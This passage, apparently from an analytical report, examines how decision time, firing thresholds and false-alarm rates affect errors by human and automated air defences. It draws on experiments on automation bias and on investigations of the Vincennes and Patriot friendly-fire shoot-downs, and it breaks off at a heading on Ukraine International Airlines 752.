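The other condition is that the errors in the readings are independent. Bogacz and his co-authors note that time averages out uncorrelated noise. If the jet's transponder is broken, sixteen unanswered queries provide no more information than one. Suppose all the readings of a given object share an error whose standard deviation is half that of the noise in one reading. With d = 1, the error rate after 16 readings is then about 19% instead of 2.3%, and it never falls below 16% however many readings follow. A fast machine reaches this floor sooner than a person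 would.

Prengaman and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensors, such as radars on different frequencies and infrared sensors, so that the same clutter or jamming is less likely to defeat them all. If each of two sensors works 95% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99.75% of the time. The second sensor adds little if both fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

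People also tend to make more mistakes when they have less time. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviewed this pattern in species from insects to primates. In the experiment in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, a 1.4-second deadline with a heavy penalty for lateness cut people's accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. Part of the reason, as Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, is that someone who wants to maximise rewards should accept less and less evidence as the deadline approaches, even though this makes their decisions less accurate.

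When people choose for themselves when to stop deliberating, they settle easy cases quickly and take longer over hard ones, so their quick decisions can be more accurate than their slow ones. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) sets out the conditions under which this happens. An officer may take 5 seconds each over obvious missiles and 40 each over jets that behave oddly, and make more mistakes with the jets. Sorting engagements by how long they took would then make rushing look safe. The time an officer took is therefore a poor substitute for the time she had, though it is often easier to reconstruct from accident records.

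Less time also weakens review. Suppose an officer who decides after 4 seconds is wrong 16% of the time, and a colleague who independently reviews each case catches four of every five mistakes. The error rate falls to about 3%. If the colleague has only a second and approves the decision without checking it, the rate stays at 16%. It also stays close to 16% if he has a full minute but looks at the same faulty display. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that AI advice and compressed decision cycles can erode deliberation even when a human is formally "in the loop". Measuring how much people defer to machines in practice requires experiments, such as the one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) on identifying military targets.

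### The threshold for firing

After weighing the evidence, the officer has some probability in mind, p, that the object is hostile. If she fires, she risks a wrong engagement, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong. If she holds fire, she risks missing a real attack, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If she thinks failing to fire at a real missile is five times worse, because it would kill her crew of two hundred, the threshold falls to 17%. Just above that threshold, about five of every six objects she fires at are harmless, but she is still right to fire, given how bad she thinks each mistake is. In a planned strike on a depot, the commander can attack next week instead, so a missed chance may be only a ninth as bad as a wrong strike, and the threshold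 rises to 90%.

This calculation shows that defenders have a reason to fire on weaker evidence than planners do, and that this reason does not depend on how much time they have. It is not a test of lawfulness, because a 17% chance is far below the reasonable certainty that positive identification requires.

The table combines time and threshold for the example with d = 1 and equal odds of a missile or a jet. It gives the share of friendly jets the officer would fire at and the share of missiles she would let through.

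| Seconds of evidence | Jets fired at, 50% threshold | Jets fired at, 17% threshold | Missiles let through, 50% threshold | Missiles let through, 17% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 87% | 31% | 2% |
| 4 | 16% | 42% | 16% | 4% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

With the same 4 seconds, lowering the threshold raises the share of jets she fires at from 16% to 42%. An investigator who compared this officer with a planner and looked only at how much time each had would attribute to lack of time the mistakes that the lower threshold caused. Time still matters, though, especially when the threshold is low. With 1 second of evidence and a 17% threshold, the officer fires at almost everything, which is also why so few missiles get past her. With 16 seconds, she can use a low threshold and still hold fire on most jets, because the evidence will usually show that they aren't missiles.

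The mathematics behind such rules goes back to the Second World War, when Abraham Wald in the United States and George Barnard in Britain independently found the best way to choose between two possibilities while evidence is still arriving (Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, 2004, *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*). Alan Turing's group at Bletchley Park used the method against the German navy's Enigma code. The decision-maker keeps observing until the evidence passes an upper or a lower limit. The best limits depend on how much is lost through each kind of error and each further observation, and on how likely each possibility was at the start. For a ship under attack, each further observation uses up time in which it could have fired, so the officer should stop observing sooner than a scientist with the same readings would.

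A machine also has a threshold, but somebody sets it in advance and fear doesn't change it. That makes the choice easier to examine than a frightened officer's, but a bad choice affects every engagement. The air-defence order "weapons free" is in effect a very low threshold, and a commander can set a machine's threshold similarly low.

Different actions can have different thresholds. Prengaman and his co-authors argue that a false action becomes less acceptable the more damage it can do, so launching a missile at a false track is worse than pointing a radar at it. A system could turn its gun towards an object when the probability of an attack is 10%, but fire only when it is much higher. The early steps then save time without risking anyone's life.

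Uncrewed machines may also justify a higher threshold. If a car drives towards a checkpoint with six soldiers behind the barrier, a missed attack could kill all six. If only a robot is there, a missed attack would destroy the robot, so its operators can wait to see what the driver does. This argument depends on who else is nearby, so it does not apply to a system that protects a crowded ship.

### Rare threats and false alarms

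Suppose a ship's system tracks 1,000 objects over a month and 10 of them are hostile. The system raises an alarm for 99% of the hostile objects and 2% of the harmless ones. Despite these low error rates, only one alarm in three is real, because the system will raise about 10 true alarms and 20 false ones (2% of 990).

An officer who fires only when an object is more than 50% likely to be hostile should hold fire when an alarm sounds and look for more evidence. With a threshold of 17%, she should fire at every alarm, and over the month she would attack about 20 harmless objects to stop 10 hostile ones. These mistakes come from rare threats combined with a low threshold, without any fault in the detector or in her reasoning.

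Time matters here because it can allow a second check. If another test has the same error rates and fails independently of the first, about 10 true alarms and fewer than one false alarm will pass both, so roughly 96% of the remaining alarms are real. A machine may be able to run that test in a fraction of a second. But if the test relies on the same radar picture, the same 20 harmless objects may well trigger it too.

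The proportion of hostile objects depends heavily on where and when a commander switches the system on. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, as they might be in a major battle, 98% of the alarms would be real. The same software with the same settings could be safe enough in open ocean during a war but dangerous in a strait full of airliners during a crisis. Prengaman and colleagues similarly argue that automatic identification is especially important in coastal waters because background traffic there is dense.

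False alarms can also occur when nothing is there. Clutter or jamming can create a false track, and one missile can look like two if two sensors report different positions for it. Shooting at nothing wastes ammunition and may endanger whatever lies beyond. The engineers also expected it to damage the crew's trust so much that the crew might stop using the automatic modes, which would slow the ship's response to a real missile.

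### How one fault becomes many engagements

Suppose an automatic gun starts classifying small civilian boats as attackers. If it engages one every 10 seconds, and its operator needs two minutes to notice the error and switch it off, it will have made 12 wrong engagements. If it needed her approval for each engagement, she might have refused the first, or approved three before becoming suspicious.

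The number 12 is an upper limit, which assumes that 12 boats are in range, the fault affects all of them, and the gun does not run out of ammunition. The number of mistakes depends mainly on the ratio between the time someone needs to notice a fault and the time the machine needs for each engagement. If each engagement took ten minutes, the operator would notice the fault before the second.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the best-known statement of this problem. According to Gizmodo, Scharre warned that in the most extreme case an autonomous weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until its magazine was empty. If other weapons of the same type shared the flaw, many could fail at once. Twenty guns with the fault described above could make 240 wrong engagements in those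 two minutes. Twenty tired gunners could also make mistakes, but they would be unlikely to make the same one at the same moment unless they had received the same wrong order.

This can matter even if the machine is more accurate on average. Suppose crews make 30 mistakes in 1,000 engagements, mostly one at a time. Over the same number of engagements, a machine makes 22 mistakes, 10 separately and 12 in a burst caused by a single fault. If each mistake does about the same harm, the machine harms fewer people by mistake but causes the worst single incident. An average error rate would hide that incident, and any test too short to trigger the fault would miss it.

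*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents not used in weapons, distinguishes "repeated exposure", in which something has more chances to go wrong, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. The gun that shoots at boats is a case of repeated exposure. A cascade might begin if the gun shared its false tracks with other ships, or if another system treated the wreckage as proof of a battle.

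Cascades could involve both sides. Foreign Policy (2018) compared the danger to a "flash crash", in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes, and called the military version a "flash war". The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that nobody could fully test or foresee how two adversaries' autonomous systems would interact at speed. This is plausible, since neither side will share its software with the other for testing. The comparison with trading shows what could happen, but it gives no estimate of how often it would.

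Designers can limit the number of wrong engagements directly. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list remote deactivation, geographical boundaries and limits on operating time in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If a weapon might otherwise fire 12 wrong shots, a four-round magazine limits it to four. So does a rule that the system must stop after four engagements until a person confirms that it is working properly, though a fifth missile may arrive during the pause. Wood and colleagues observe that early autonomous weapons were comparatively simple and constrained, while AI makes longer and more open-ended deployments possible. Longer deployments give a fault more time to appear, often with nobody close enough to see it.

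### The case that machines reduce the risk

The calculations so far assume that the only drawback of waiting is the chance of a miss. For a ship under attack, waiting also leaves time for fewer shots. If one interceptor has probability P of stopping a missile, M independent attempts stop it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^M, the formula that Prengaman and colleagues use. With P = 70%, one shot stops 70% of missiles, two stop 91% and three stop 97.3%.

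Suppose the officer can decide after 4 seconds and still have time for three shots, or wait until 16 seconds and have time for two. In the example with d = 1 and a 50% threshold, waiting cuts the share of friendly jets she fires at from 16% to 2.3%. It also cuts the share of missiles that hit the ship from 18% to 11%, because she recognises more of them. Waiting is therefore safer for both the friendly pilots and her crew. But if waiting leaves her time for only one shot, 32% of the missiles hit the ship. Waiting then protects the pilots but puts her crew at greater risk, and the best time to decide is somewhere in between. Bogacz and his colleagues prove that such an optimum exists for several ways of scoring speed and accuracy, none of which includes deaths among the crew.

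People can be the slowest part of a defence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the U.S. Air Force's Air University, argues that shrinking reaction times could turn the people who approve or supervise shots into liabilities, and gives the Phalanx gun as an example. Whitely (2001) describes a scenario in which a landing ship outside the fleet's data network survives because its defences automatically shoot down a missile that got past the other ships. This scenario shows what designers hope for and is not evidence of how the system performs in battle.

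Automation can also give people more time. The earlier missile, at 900 metres per second, left the officer 5 seconds to decide. If software takes over tracking and aiming and cuts system time by 8 seconds, she has 13. With d = 1, her error falls from 13% to just under 4%, and she still makes the decision herself. Ousborne (1993) wanted something like this division of labour for warships, with automation to shorten reaction times and better command features so that people could direct and monitor the system under complex rules of engagement.

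Commanders may spend those 8 seconds on more targets instead, and the enemy's actions also affect how much time they have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational, but expects that a race to develop military AI will leave less time for decisions in a crisis. If both sides buy faster systems, each may end up with no more time than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same tension between better detection and less time for verification.

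The strongest reply to worries about accuracy is that accuracy depends on the kind of target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that in a war between regular armies, telling lawful from unlawful targets often means recognising objects, such as tanks, jets or the radio signature of a radar. Machines can do this reliably, and their mistakes are fairly predictable. For instance, an anti-tank weapon may confuse a tank with heavy construction machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, so the danger depends partly on how people use it.

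This argument is persuasive for military equipment in places with few civilians. It is less persuasive when the decision depends on what somebody intends. A friendly jet and an attacking one may look identical on radar, and a pick-up truck looks the same whether it carries fighters or farm workers. Predictable mistakes are also useful only if the commander knows what is in the area, and she may have to judge that before launch.

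### Which premises hold for machines

The time available for a decision depends on distance and speed, so it limits machines as much as people. But machines need less of that time, so the claim that less time makes them misjudge more targets is the weakest part of the argument. It holds when the sensors or the behaviour of the people being observed limit how fast evidence arrives, but not when a machine can collect plenty of independent evidence in a second. If the machine's errors are systematic, having 60 seconds instead of 1 hardly improves its accuracy.

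When a machine has a blind spot, time matters most for the person who supervises it. She may know something the sensors do not, such as that a squadron is coming home early or that fishermen use this channel on Fridays. She might connect this knowledge to the track on her screen in 30 seconds, but almost certainly not in 2. Short decision times are therefore most dangerous when the main safeguard against a blind spot is a human with separate information. A supervisor who knows only what the machine shows her will benefit much less from extra time.

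The problems of setting a firing threshold and avoiding false alarms apply fully to machines, and more time does not remove either one. Commanders need to choose a threshold that suits the place and change it when the traffic changes. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that people should move from controlling each action towards command, in which leaders state their intent and set a risk threshold in advance. This could work when there is too little time to approve every shot, but only if the leaders' understanding of the area is still correct when the machine fires.

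The claim that faults spread holds best for machines that fire repeatedly without approval, share software and have large magazines. It is much weaker when the number of engagements is strictly limited. A missile defence that fires two interceptors at one incoming object and then waits for a person has little opportunity to repeat an error, even if it decides in half a second. A drone that searches a town for eight hours may have plenty of time for each decision and still repeat the same mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

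## Experiments on people deciding with machine advice under time pressure

In theory, people catch fewer of a machine's mistakes when they are short of time. Most researchers who have tested this studied people who do not operate weapons, on tasks such as matching faces or estimating tumour cells, and only some of them varied the time limit.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

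In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. They also told participants that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

Cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to count all trials with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right. A regression on only the trials with wrong advice is a better guide to how often a wrong recommendation does harm. Adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, it estimates the rates at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%)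 and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports this in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for civilians, far above the rates for automation bias. The cadet figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet had no reason to change it. The paper counts 516 trials, which is close to the total of about 519 expected if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them.

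Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was not, while civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but both show cadets switching less than civilians. Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

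The researchers used two time limits, but they also varied how much of the aircraft was visible and did not report the effect of time separately. The results therefore don't show what an extra three seconds would have done.

### What training appears to change

The gap between cadets and civilians is the best evidence so far that military training reduces automation bias, but it is indirect. Cadets study decision-making and military technology, and West Point teaches all of them something about AI. But they also chose a military career, are more likely than the civilians to be men, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians did.

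The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, little better than chance. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI, but neither of those factors predicted who would accept wrong advice. If training did make the difference, it probably worked through something the survey did not measure.

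The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. They could test this by randomly assigning some cadets to a course on machine advice and comparing them with cadets who had not yet taken it. The course would also need to teach people when to accept advice, since the cadets did no better than civilians on the study's measure of aversion to it.

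People also train by learning from their mistakes, and a naval game shows how this can go wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 video game players who each commanded five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players made one decision a minute, with 30 seconds for each, and learned their final score only at the end of a game of up to seven minutes.

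The defence adviser favoured sending aircraft at once and in groups, but players scored higher when they sent them late and a few at a time. After a bad game, many players left their defence unchanged and instead delayed their attack, which mattered less. Players were also more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins, though the effect was modest (r = −0.30). Parakh and Feigh never varied the 30 seconds, so their results do not show whether haste caused the confusion. The results do suggest that a crew with several machine advisers may respond to an accident by changing the wrong thing.

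### Three effects of less time

Less time can change a decision made with machine advice in three ways. People may be less accurate before they see the advice, they may accept more correct advice, and they may accept more wrong advice. A simple formula shows how these combine when there are two possible answers:

final accuracy = h + r × (a − h)

Here h is how often the person is right without help, a is how often the machine is right, and r is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. The formula assumes people follow good and bad advice equally often when they disagree with it.

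Suppose an officer classifies 100 radar tracks as friendly or hostile. With plenty of time, she gets 70 right on her own and switches to the machine's answer in 30% of the cases where it differs from hers. When rushed, she gets only 60 right on her own. The table shows how many she gets right after seeing the machine's advice.

| Officer's situation | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 40% of the time |
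|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time, gives way in 30% of disagreements | 76 | 61 |
| Rushed, gives way in 30% | 69 | 54 |
| Rushed, gives way in 50% | 75 | 50 |

When a person has to decide quickly, relying more on a machine that gives good advice recovers nearly all the performance she loses to time pressure. If the advice is bad, relying on it more makes her do worse than she would have done alone.

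The last two rows differ only in how often she accepts the machine's advice. If her mistakes and the machine's are independent, the good machine's advice contradicts 36 of her wrong answers and 6 of her right ones. If she accepts the advice in 50% of disagreements instead of 30%, she corrects about seven more wrong answers and abandons about one more right one. The bad machine's advice contradicts 16 of her wrong answers and 36 of her right ones, so the same increase leads her to correct about three more wrong answers and abandon about seven more right ones.

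Advice helps whenever the machine is right more often than the person, and being rushed lowers the person's accuracy. Following a machine that is right 65% of the time would lower this officer's accuracy when she has plenty of time and raise it when she is rushed. Greater reliance on advice under time pressure is therefore not necessarily a bias, and an experiment meant to show bias must also measure what happens when the advice is wrong.

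### Experiments that varied the time

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured all three effects. They recruited 129 people online, showed them pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers had told participants this.

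| Viewing time | Right without advice | Right with advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

The figures without advice are derived from the averages Hua and colleagues report. Less viewing time lowered accuracy, and advice helped most when time was shortest. The difference between the gains from advice at 2 and 10 seconds was statistically significant but small (d = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation).

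In all three conditions, participants ended up about halfway between their own accuracy and the system's, which corresponds to an r of 50%, 51% and 49%. The formula therefore suggests that they changed more answers after 2 seconds mainly because more of their first answers were wrong. The title suggests instead that hurried people defer more to the machine. Hua and colleagues also note that less accurate first answers gave participants more occasions to disagree with the system.

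The evidence on wrong advice is less clear. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), because the system made only two mistakes per condition, so they are weak evidence that haste makes wrong advice more harmful. Participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that participants who disagreed with the system deferred to it about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong.

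In every condition, people with the system's help did worse than the system alone. They overruled it when it was right and often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. A force that used human checking only to raise average accuracy on a task like this would do better without it. The result does not rule out that a person who knows something the machine doesn't could improve accuracy, because participants had only the photographs, which had disappeared by the time the system gave its verdict.

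Experts may cope better with a deadline than people recruited online. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown and the rest had no time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

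Without the AI, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without a countdown and 12.2 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of time on accuracy was weak overall and was not significant in an analysis of all the conditions together.

The experts relied more on the AI's advice under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), a shift of nearly half a standard deviation. More experienced experts relied on the advice less. Each step up through four bands of professional experience went with a score about 0.06 lower, a difference roughly the same size as the effect of the countdown. The researchers could not assign experience, so this is a correlation, but it fits the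 idea that skilled people are harder to sway.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting cases in which an expert first placed an image correctly above or below 25% tumour cells, then got it wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 25% threshold matters for DNA sequencing. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown, so by this measure time pressure did not make wrong advice more persuasive. But the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

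These counts are so small that, with 19 cases in one condition, even a 50% increase in the other would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers did not test the difference in error sizes for significance, and some experts may also have changed their minds between rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI. Although the AI reduced the average error, on the question of 25% it led experts to replace 38 right answers with wrong ones and only 29 wrong answers with right ones.

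Earlier work is similarly mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and others in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high. Most of the extra errors were missed items, as one would expect when people run out of time to search a bag. An air-defence officer who already has a track on her screen has a different task. The automated aid did not help the screeners, who were right 86.3% of the time with it and 88.3% without it.

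### When the advice arrives

Participants in the face-matching task answered before seeing the machine's verdict, but in a control room the machine's label may already be on the screen when the operator first looks. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this order matters. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Some received the AI's recommendation and an explanation before answering, some received them only after giving a first answer, some received no advice, and some received a mixture.

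The larger of two experiments had 316 participants and used on-screen timers in half of the conditions. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster and accepted more wrong advice than those in the other conditions. Without time pressure, this difference did not appear. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for the third effect, but it depends on when people see the recommendation. Asking people for their own answer before showing the recommendation may protect them from bad advice, but it takes time that a ship's officer may not have.

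In the smaller experiment, with 159 people, the timer went on and off in five-minute blocks. People changed their behaviour when time pressure first appeared and kept the new behaviour after the timer was gone. If crews behave the same way, habits from fast decisions could carry over into slower ones, and more time would not immediately make them more careful. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who accepted too much wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. An armed force might be able to identify such people in training.

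Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to look at a problem and how long they had to make a final decision after the AI's advice. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to look at the problem depended on the task.

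Participants generally tended to stick to their first answers, and someone with only a moment left may have no time to reconsider. This differs from the common picture of a hurried operator who approves whatever the machine recommends. A short deadline after the advice could therefore stop an officer from abandoning a correct first judgement, but also from correcting a mistaken one. With a veto window, the machine's decision prevails instead, because the machine fires if the officer runs out of time.

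The table compares the experiments that offer the most direct evidence on wrong advice or on decisions against the clock.

| Experiment | People | Time for each decision | Quality of advice | Effect of less time on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | 10 or 7 seconds | Right or wrong at random | Not tested |
| Parakh and Feigh | 26 video game players | 30 seconds | Below the best available strategy | Not tested |
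| Hua and colleagues | 129 people online | 2, 5 or 10 seconds of viewing | 92.3% right | No significant increase |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 10 seconds or no limit | Highly accurate on about half the images | Equally frequent, with larger errors |
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 316 people | Timers or no timers | Sometimes wrong | Increase when advice came first |

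### From the laboratory to a weapon

The stakes in these experiments were small. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total, and the players of the naval game earned $15 to $25. Fear might make a real officer check more carefully or fixate on one explanation, and experiments with such small rewards cannot show which. Only the cadets came from the armed forces, and they had not yet served as officers.

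The mistakes in the advice were artificial too. Advice that is right or wrong at random gives participants many chances to see it fail. A good military system may be right for months, and its operators may stop checking. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which *What is Human in Judgment?* cites, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The laboratory rates could therefore be too low for operators of a reliable system on a quiet watch, though they could also be too high for a trained crew that knows its system's weaknesses.

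The participants worked alone, so the results do not show whether a second operator would catch a mistake or repeat it. The experiments also focused on people who act on wrong advice. Operators can instead fail to act because no alarm sounded, but *What is Human in Judgment?* could not measure this because its participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

The tasks scored cadets on accuracy and penalised them no more for calling a friendly aircraft hostile than for calling a hostile one friendly. They therefore did not reproduce an officer's reasons for firing on weak evidence. On a warship, an officer may accept a machine's "hostile" much more readily than its "friendly", and an average acceptance rate would not show this difference.

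In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants played drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice, while weighing risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. The timed decisions in the experiments in this section lasted between 2 and 30 seconds, which covers only the fast end of the engagement continuum. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a targeting team with a week makes fewer mistakes than one with an hour.

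## Investigations of mistaken shoot-downs by air defences

Unlike the participants in these experiments, air-defence crews decide whether to fire live missiles. After their worst mistakes, investigators reconstruct what the screens displayed and what people believed. Armed forces have let machines act within seconds in air defence for longer than in almost any other area.

Most of these cases involve identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. IFF has several modes, some encrypted, and civilian air traffic controllers use it too. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly or civilian, but silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be broken or the ship's own equipment may have failed.

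### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation in 1988. He could compare the crew's memories with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. His findings give roughly this sequence, in GMT:

- **06:47.** Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes, already in a gun battle with Iranian boats, detected it almost immediately, about 47 nautical miles away.
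- **The next few minutes.** The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code. An operator also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the same airport. The crew looked for the flight in a timetable, missed it, and began to call the track an F-14 fighter.
- **Until 06:54.** The ship broadcast warnings and got no reply. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the recorded data had it climbing steadily.
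- **06:54.** The captain authorised two missiles, which destroyed the airliner about 8 nautical miles away.

Fogarty found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and considered this short time a significant factor. He also pointed to stress, fixation on the task and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. Aegis had worked as designed, but its large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from smaller ones.

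More time might have prevented the shoot-down, because the airliner would have kept climbing and somebody might have noticed. However, the consoles already showed the correct altitude, and checking it took seconds. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, tracked the airliner during the same minutes, and its captain, who was not fighting gunboats at the time, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Workload and expectation therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the time available.

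### Two Patriot losses in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to its base. As it began to descend, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the radar screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

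The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the shoot-down. The missile battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because its programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder also had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

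US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran American operations in the region, held its own inquiry. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM's investigators blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors.

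The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its changing flight path provided new evidence. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so this crew may have had enough time but been trained not to use it. The ministry does not report how much of the minute they used.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US Navy, two F/A-18s were flying south after bombing targets in Baghdad, and an early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but labelled them "unknown" and did not match its tracks to the friendly ones. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile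 that would land in the area the unit was defending.

The operator ordered the firing units to switch to operate mode, and a few seconds later the system engaged the jet automatically. The operator had not examined the track first and had not been monitoring the available information, including a report that the jets were friendly. Because the system needed no further approval, the order to change mode was in effect the decision to fire. Only those few seconds remained to veto the engagement, which was probably too little time for anyone to find the report and act on it.

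CNA does not give the total time available. A longer veto window would have helped only if the operator had used it to look at the track. A check before the mode change would probably have saved the jet, because the correct identification already existed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three weaknesses behind the Patriot accidents. Encrypted IFF, which had already failed in many training exercises, performed very poorly. Batteries shared too little information with other air-defence systems. The Patriot's operating procedures were "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

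In 30 days in Iraq, the batteries engaged 9 ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. These conditions were very different from a heavy missile attack. The Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. In the F/A-18 case, the operator controlled the mode but gave the order without checking what the system had found, which shows why those supporting changes mattered.

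### Ukraine International Airlines 752

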